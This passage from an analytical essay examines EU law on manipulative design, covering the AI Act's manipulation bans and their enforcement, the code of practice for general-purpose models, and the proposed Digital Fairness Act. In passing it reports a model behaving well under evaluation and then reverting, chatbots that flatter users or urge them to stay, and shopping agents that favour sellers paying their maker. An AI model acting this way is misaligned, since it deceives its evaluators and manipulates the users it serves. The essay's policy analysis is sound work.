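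One objection is that the definition covers far too much, since few people know how any recommender system works. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems aren't meant to influence decisions, that a "technique" must leave people unaware predictably, not just occasionally, and that the Act bans only techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause harm. They accept that the definition would cover messages refined through repeated A/B tests and personalisation. Huawei funded the paper, but the definition is broader than one would expect a technology company to want.

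Their replies are sound, but they leave the word "subliminal" with little effect, because the conditions on distortion and harm then decide nearly every case. The definition also matters less than it did in 2023. The draft they were discussing banned only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators broadened the provision before adopting it. A technique that isn't subliminal can now qualify as manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's guidelines also describe subliminal influence in almost the same three parts as Bermúdez and colleagues, though most of the guidelines' examples are still hidden images, sounds and sensations.

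### Slow harms and hidden influence

The harm threshold is a more serious weakness. Someone might lose twenty minutes a day to each of six apps, and each company could say its share was trivial. The European Commission mentions the cumulative effects of multiple actions but doesn't explain how to divide responsibility between companies. The threshold also suits sudden losses better than slow changes of mind. An assistant that makes a user a little more certain of her opinions every week may never cause a single identifiable bad decision. Bermúdez and colleagues add that neither law nor psychology has a well-developed idea of what counts as mental harm.

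Defenders of the ban's narrow scope usually argue that such large fines should apply only to the worst cases, and that other laws deal with the rest. Large platforms have to assess and reduce the risks of their designs, and consumer law covers misleading or aggressive selling. This argument is reasonable for social media feeds and shops, but less convincing for a chatbot that isn't part of a large platform and isn't selling anything, such as one that flatters users because they rate flattery highly.

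Hidden influence is also hard to prove. Users can't complain about something they haven't noticed, and an investigator can't tell from one person's chat what that person would have done otherwise. The law lowers the burden of proof somewhat, because authorities need only show that distortion and harm are reasonably likely. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect whether an authority finds a causal link, which should discourage companies from relying on secrecy.

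The best evidence of manipulation will often be the company's own A/B tests, such as a lender's comparison of its chatbot with and without a line saying that an offer ends tonight. An inspector would have to obtain the results, but that is easier than reconstructing what a borrower was thinking. Tests run by the inspector may be less reliable, because a model may detect that it is being tested. The Commission's examples of deception include a system that behaves well under evaluation and then reverts to its earlier behaviour.

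### Who enforces the bans

A company that breaks either ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A lender with an annual turnover of €10 million would risk a fine of up to €700,000. Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that each member state had to appoint by August 2025 to enforce the Act.

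Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law, changed which authority oversees the largest companies. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has had sole responsibility for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Instagram's feed, and for AI that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. The Commission can inspect these companies, accept binding commitments from them and impose daily penalties. National authorities still deal with most other systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists financial institutions among the exceptions to the AI Office's role, so if the lender with the pushy chatbot is a bank, it would probably answer to a national authority.

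In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules of procedure for its new cases. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. That would help with harms that take a long time to appear. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

The amendment left the two manipulation bans in force and added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices.

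No authority appears to have announced a fine or a finding against a company under either manipulation ban by early December 2026, 22 months after the bans took effect. Companies may still have dropped plans or changed products because of the bans, on their lawyers' advice. But an authority has little reason to use the bans first if it can stop the same practice under consumer law without having to prove significant harm.

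### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The bans apply to a system and what it does to people. The Act also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, the large models that other products run on. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet these duties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under the code, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control.

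The code addresses models that could help someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers that sign it agree to assess this risk before release, reduce it to a level they can justify as acceptable, and report to the AI Office. An unusually persuasive model therefore falls under the code even if nobody has yet built a harmful product on it, while a chatbot that financially ruins a few hundred borrowers falls mainly under the bans.

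The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model developers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the code leaves developers to define what level of risk is acceptable, so they face Google DeepMind's problem of deciding when a model is too persuasive to release.

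## The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act

The AI Act leaves the shop's midnight message to consumer law because one unwanted pair of boots is not a significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to rewrite consumer law. Its draft Digital Fairness Act would apply to any business that targets consumers in the EU, whether or not the business uses AI, and its main ban on manipulation would not depend on serious harm. According to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still approve the draft.

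### From 27 national laws to one

The draft act would replace the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading claims, aggressive selling and other practices that distort consumers' decisions. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, so there are 27 national versions. These laws already prohibit many such practices, including falsely advertising that only two items are left in stock.

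A study that the Commission published in 2022 found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers, according to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Not all of those designs were necessarily illegal. The Commission blames weak enforcement, legal uncertainty and diverging national rules for the problem, and says traders have too little incentive to aim for high standards (European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*).

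A regulation, unlike a directive, applies directly and in the same words in every member state. Uniformity is the official reason for moving from a directive to a regulation, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) finds a more important reason in the draft's preamble. The Commission wants to investigate some breaches itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

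A drawback of uniform rules is that governments would have little room to protect their own consumers more strictly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the existing exceptions would survive, including those for financial services and doorstep selling.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft's title is misleading, because it would cover market stalls as well as websites, as does the directive it would replace. They would call it the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation. Most of the new material is in one chapter on digital fairness, which contains nearly twenty specific obligations.

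### What Article 25 leaves out

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. However, the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes what its users supply, such as a social network or a marketplace, so the ban does not cover a shop that sells only its own goods.

Article 25 also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law covers. For example, the directive covers a marketplace's false countdown, and data protection law covers a social network's cookie banner that hides the "refuse" button. This leaves little for Article 25 to cover, though the Commission did use it against X's blue ticks. Months before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued that the Digital Services Act's scope and enforcement were insufficient to prevent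 harmful design.

Article 10 of the draft uses much of Article 25's wording and extends it to every trader with an online interface. It would prohibit interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. Because likelihood is enough, an authority would not have to find a customer whom the design had actually fooled.

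"Economic behaviour" includes the use of free services, because Article 3(3) treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A design that keeps someone scrolling past midnight could therefore break the law even if they never buy anything.

### Who has to act

The draft uses bans, defaults, tools and disclosures. A ban protects people even if they do nothing. A default does too, but lets them choose otherwise. A tool such as an off switch protects only those who find and use it, and a disclosure helps only those who read it and have an alternative.

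| Subject | What the draft would do | Type of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces (Article 10) | Prohibit deceptive or manipulative designs | Ban |
| Targeted adverts (Article 12) | Prohibit profiling of known minors and profiling with sensitive data | Ban |
| Personalised prices (Article 13) | Prohibit likely harm to known minors and vulnerable people | Ban with conditions |
| Virtual currencies (Article 14) | Show prices in real money; keep the currency off for minors unless a parent approves | Disclosure; default for minors |
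| Addictive features (Article 17) | Let users switch them off | Tool |
| Subscriptions | Require active acceptance after a free trial, reminders and a cancellation button | Default, disclosure and tool |
| AI agents (Articles 26 and 27) | Make users choose how much the agent may do alone; require information | Required choice, tool and disclosure |

### The blacklist and the midnight message

Alongside the general ban, Article 10 refers to a blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority that finds one on a website doesn't have to prove that it influenced anyone. According to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the draft's full list of banned practices has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. Reports on the draft mention these among them:

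- false claims of scarcity;
- fake notifications;
- boxes ticked in advance to add extras;
- repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision;
- refusals made deliberately complicated;
- screens that present refusing as a mistake, or the highlighted option as the only one.

Amazon's old link, "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping", looks like an example of the last entry.

The midnight message about the boots is accurate, so it isn't a false claim of scarcity. An authority would have to rely on the general ban and show that the timing was likely to manipulate customers or distort what they bought. The shop's own sales tests could provide evidence. Proving this would still be harder than spotting a blacklisted design, but much easier than proving the significant harm that the AI Act requires.

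The Commission could add new practices to the digital part of the blacklist as companies invent them, using delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. At present, only the full legislative process can change the list. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the power is too broad, because the EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature.

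### A wider but demanding test of vulnerability

The 2005 directive recognises vulnerability due to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the draft keeps age and credulity, refers to disability, and adds a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A healthy man of 40 whose wife died last week could therefore count as vulnerable. The draft is closer to what Xu and colleagues proposed, because it covers a person's situation as well as the groups they belong to. It could also cover severe loneliness, which the Commission excludes from the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability.

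But the words "of such gravity" exclude many ordinary weaknesses. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness as conditions that can change how people respond to a seller. Most people who are tired at midnight could not show that their tiredness was grave enough. The general ban on manipulation could still protect them as ordinary consumers.

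### "Reasonable certainty"

The rules on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things about someone, are weaker than they appear. Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling only if they draw on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, or if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that it is targeting a minor. The Digital Services Act already imposes similar limits on online platforms, so the ban would mainly affect other traders.

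The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, its study of the costs and benefits of different options, included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities. Article 12 doesn't include that ban, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It might therefore not apply to an advertiser that learned from shopping data that an adult had just been bereaved, because bereavement isn't on the EU's list of sensitive data.

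Article 13 would ban profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Pricing software estimates probabilities. Suppose a hotel website estimates that each of 1,000 guests has a 70% chance of travelling to a close relative's funeral, and raises the price for all of them. If the estimates are sound, the company knows that about 700 of the guests are bereaved, but it can still argue that it wasn't reasonably certain that any particular guest was.

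A court might reject that defence, and Parliament could remove it by making the test depend on what the software targets. But as written, the rule gives companies a reason not to examine closely what their software targets. Both articles add that traders don't have to process more personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. That clause is sensible because a shop would otherwise have to investigate whether every customer was grieving or in debt to learn whether it could set her a personal price.

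Article 13 also gives little protection to the passenger whose phone battery is running out. She may not count as vulnerable, because nothing has impaired her judgement. The broader US bans on personalised pricing would protect her better.

### Gems, loot boxes and parents

Games often sell their own currency and price items in it, which makes spending harder to follow. If 500 gems cost €4.99, a sword priced at 120 gems costs about €1.20. A player who bought 2,000 gems for €14.99 would pay about 90 cents for the same sword. Article 14 would require traders to show the real-money value, or an estimate of it, next to the price in the game's currency. If a product is aimed at minors or known to be used by them, the currency would stay disabled for minors until a parent approved it.

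The draft treats adults and children differently in its rules on loot boxes, which are paid boxes with random contents. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), sellers would have to disclose the odds, and every player could disable the boxes. Minors would be barred from buying them and from using features that let players pay to win or progress.

### An off switch for autoplay

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this draft and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (counts of consecutive days of use, which users lose if they miss a day) and certain interactions with AI. The rule would cover features that encourage compulsive use by design or in a way the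 company could reasonably foresee, so a company couldn't avoid it just by denying intent.

The Act would protect adults mainly by letting them turn off attention-maximising features. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this approach leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. She fears companies will repeat what they did with cookie banners, making the controls so irritating that people blame the law.

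The Commission has a point about consumers' experience, as a hypothetical example shows. Of 100 users, 60 like autoplay and 40 would rather not have it, and one in four in each group would change a default they disliked.

| Starting position | Users who change it | Users left with the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|
| On, with an off switch | 10 of the 40 who dislike it | 30 |
| Off, with an on switch | 15 of the 60 who like it | 45 |

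By this count, the off switch does better, but the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Someone who likes autoplay and doesn't have it must press "play" again, while someone who dislikes it and can't stop may lose an hour of sleep. The company would also gladly tell people how to turn autoplay on, so fewer than 45 people would probably remain stuck with the wrong setting if autoplay started off. But the company has little reason to help people turn autoplay off, and few may look for an off switch that nobody points out, just as most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' study had kept the default feed.

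Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is some evidence of demand, but people who answer such consultations are unusually interested in the subject, and the figure excludes those who opposed any action.

A third solution would be to ask everyone once, with two equally prominent buttons. The draft does this for AI agents but not for autoplay. Asking would take users a few seconds, and regulators wouldn't have to guess what most people want. People could still choose autoplay and regret it later, so the switch would have to stay easy to reach.

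If a companion chatbot's messages urging users to stay at the end of a conversation count as AI interactions that encourage excessive use, adults in the EU could turn them off. The new California and New York laws don't give adults that option. However, a lonely user who enjoys hearing "I need you" might never turn the messages off.

Companies may also treat the switch as a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features covered by Article 17 could already be unlawful under the general bans, even if users can turn them off, and wants the text to settle the matter. The text should confirm that they can be, because otherwise a company could run a plainly manipulative feature and defend it by pointing to a switch that few users had found.

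### Trials, renewals and cancelling

Stanciuc reports that under the EU draft, a free trial could not become a paid subscription unless the customer actively accepted, whereas the US order against Amazon still allows a properly disclosed trial to convert if the customer does nothing. Sellers would also have to send renewal reminders, let customers cancel online in a few clicks with a termination button, and let them reach a human.

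Ending a trial unless the customer agrees to continue is probably the strongest of these protections, because someone who forgets the trial pays nothing. Customers can miss a reminder, and even a good cancellation button helps only those who remember that they have a subscription. The drawback is that someone who wanted the service could lose access until she presses "accept".

### One app before and after

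A hypothetical workout app shows how the rules would combine. New users get seven days free and then pay €13 a month unless they cancel, which they can do only by email. A countdown timer on the sign-up page gives them ten minutes to claim a discount, but it restarts whenever they return. When one video ends, the next plays automatically.

| Feature | What would have to change | What could stay |
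|---|---|---|
| Countdown | The clock would have to go, because the offer doesn't really end | A true deadline on a page that isn't otherwise manipulative |
| Free trial | Users would have to accept the paid plan actively | The trial itself |
| Renewal | The app would have to send reminders | Automatic renewal |
| Cancellation | A button would have to replace the email | An offer to stay, if the app doesn't keep repeating it |
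| Autoplay | The app would have to provide an off switch | Autoplay as the starting setting |

The false clock is already illegal under the 2005 directive, so the draft would mainly make enforcement easier. The change to the trial would cost the company most. Suppose 10,000 people start a trial, 4,000 of them become paying members, and 1,500 of those never open the app again. If those 1,500 wouldn't have pressed "accept", the company would lose €19,500 a month in fees from people who were getting nothing for their money.

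According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 29 bans conduct that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter, and it expressly includes interface design. The company could therefore breach it by hiding the autoplay switch five menus deep. If the app asked a user every evening whether she wanted autoplay back, it could also breach the blacklist's entry on repeated requests.

### Agents that work for two masters

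The rules on AI agents apply to software that can make decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention. This definition is separate from the AI Act's. Dolejš cites a law firm's warning that it could therefore include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. An agent would still be covered even if its user approved every purchase.

When someone first used an agent, she would have to choose one of three settings:

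1. She confirms every contract the agent proposes.
2. She confirms only certain contracts, according to her own criteria, such as a maximum price.
3. She confirms nothing, and the agent makes contracts alone.

The user could change the setting at any time, and the trader would have to send her a lasting record of her choice. When asking for approval, an agent would also have to tell her the price and who the seller is. A user who chose the second setting with a limit of €30 could let the agent order her groceries, but it would have to tell her before buying a €139 annual subscription.

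These settings limit the damage a manipulative page can do to an agent, which is useful because agents often fell for dark patterns in tests. But the €30 limit would not stop a €13 subscription unless she had also told the agent to ask about subscriptions. It is also unclear whether Article 10 bans a page that fools only software, because the article refers to designs that deceive or manipulate consumers. Legislators could easily add a line about systems acting for consumers.

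An agent might also favour sellers that pay its maker. Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the impact assessment cites, says a duty to provide information should stop agents from becoming "double agents". That may be optimistic, because a warning and "Sponsored" labels did little to make a chatbot less persuasive in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment. Requiring an agent to rank products only by the user's criteria would protect users better than telling them about a conflict of interest.

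### Investigations and fines

National consumer authorities currently enforce the rules and coordinate on cross-border cases. A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate the most widespread breaches itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. For comparable cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if no turnover figure is available.

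The difference between national and Commission fines could be large. For a company that earns €10 billion worldwide, including €500 million in the countries where it broke the rules, a national ceiling of 4% would allow a fine of €20 million, while the Commission's ceiling would be €600 million. Under the present cooperation rules, a breach has a "Union dimension" if it is likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together containing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If that threshold stays, national authorities would still handle a manipulative app popular in only five countries.

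Any breach of the digital fairness chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice. For example, an authority that found a required off switch missing wouldn't have to prove that this had changed anyone's behaviour.

### What €13.7 billion measures

The impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that this includes the value of lost time as well as money. In March the consumer organisation BEUC had estimated that unfair online practices cause at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year (*Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is harm that a law might prevent and the second is money that consumers lose now.

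Divided among about 450 million people, €13.7 billion is roughly €30 each. Any such total depends heavily on the value assigned to an hour. If 100 million people each got back one hour a month, the benefit would be €6 billion a year at €5 an hour and €12 billion at €10. The total also depends on how many people would use the off switch and how many of the saved hours they had wanted back. The estimate is a fair reason to think the problem is large, but it is too uncertain to serve as a forecast of what households will save.

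### Support, objections and the timetable

Before the proposal came out, the Council of the European Union (2026) had recognised in its conclusions that the existing rules on dark patterns and addictive features had gaps. In the public consultation, 70% of respondents supported binding EU rules, according to *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*. BEUC backs the proposal, and its director general, Agustín Reyna, called it "a much-needed tool" to give people back control of their time and money online.

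*Digital Fairness Act* (Steininger, 2026) reports that the games industry has protested most loudly, because the draft would regulate the core of the free-to-play business, in which games cost nothing to start and earn money from purchases during play. A group of 22 organisations, including the trade body Video Games Europe, had already urged the Commission to avoid excessive regulation. Studios would have to redesign their in-game shops, and games that rely on selling random rewards to teenagers would lose that income. Some studios might charge for the game instead, which would exclude children whose parents can't pay but would let everyone see the cost in advance.

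A more general complaint is that the new regulation would overlap with existing laws. A single screen on a social network could be subject to the Digital Services Act, data protection law, the AI Act and the new regulation, with different authorities enforcing them. Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants stricter rules than the industry does, also asks for clarification of how these laws relate. But the objection is weak for a business like the workout app, which is not an online platform. Goodwin (2025) observed before the proposal that the EU's other digital laws are deliberately narrow and leave gaps in consumer protection.

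The new rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that would require redesigns across the consumer internet. Large companies could probably meet that deadline, since they already test new screens routinely. A small shop that rents its checkout from a software supplier would have to wait for the supplier to change it. The draft makes no exception for small businesses, although authorities would consider a company's size when setting penalties.

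In 2025, Goodwin expected that the law could enter into force by late 2027. On that schedule, companies would have to comply from late 2028. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and they could change both the rules and the date.
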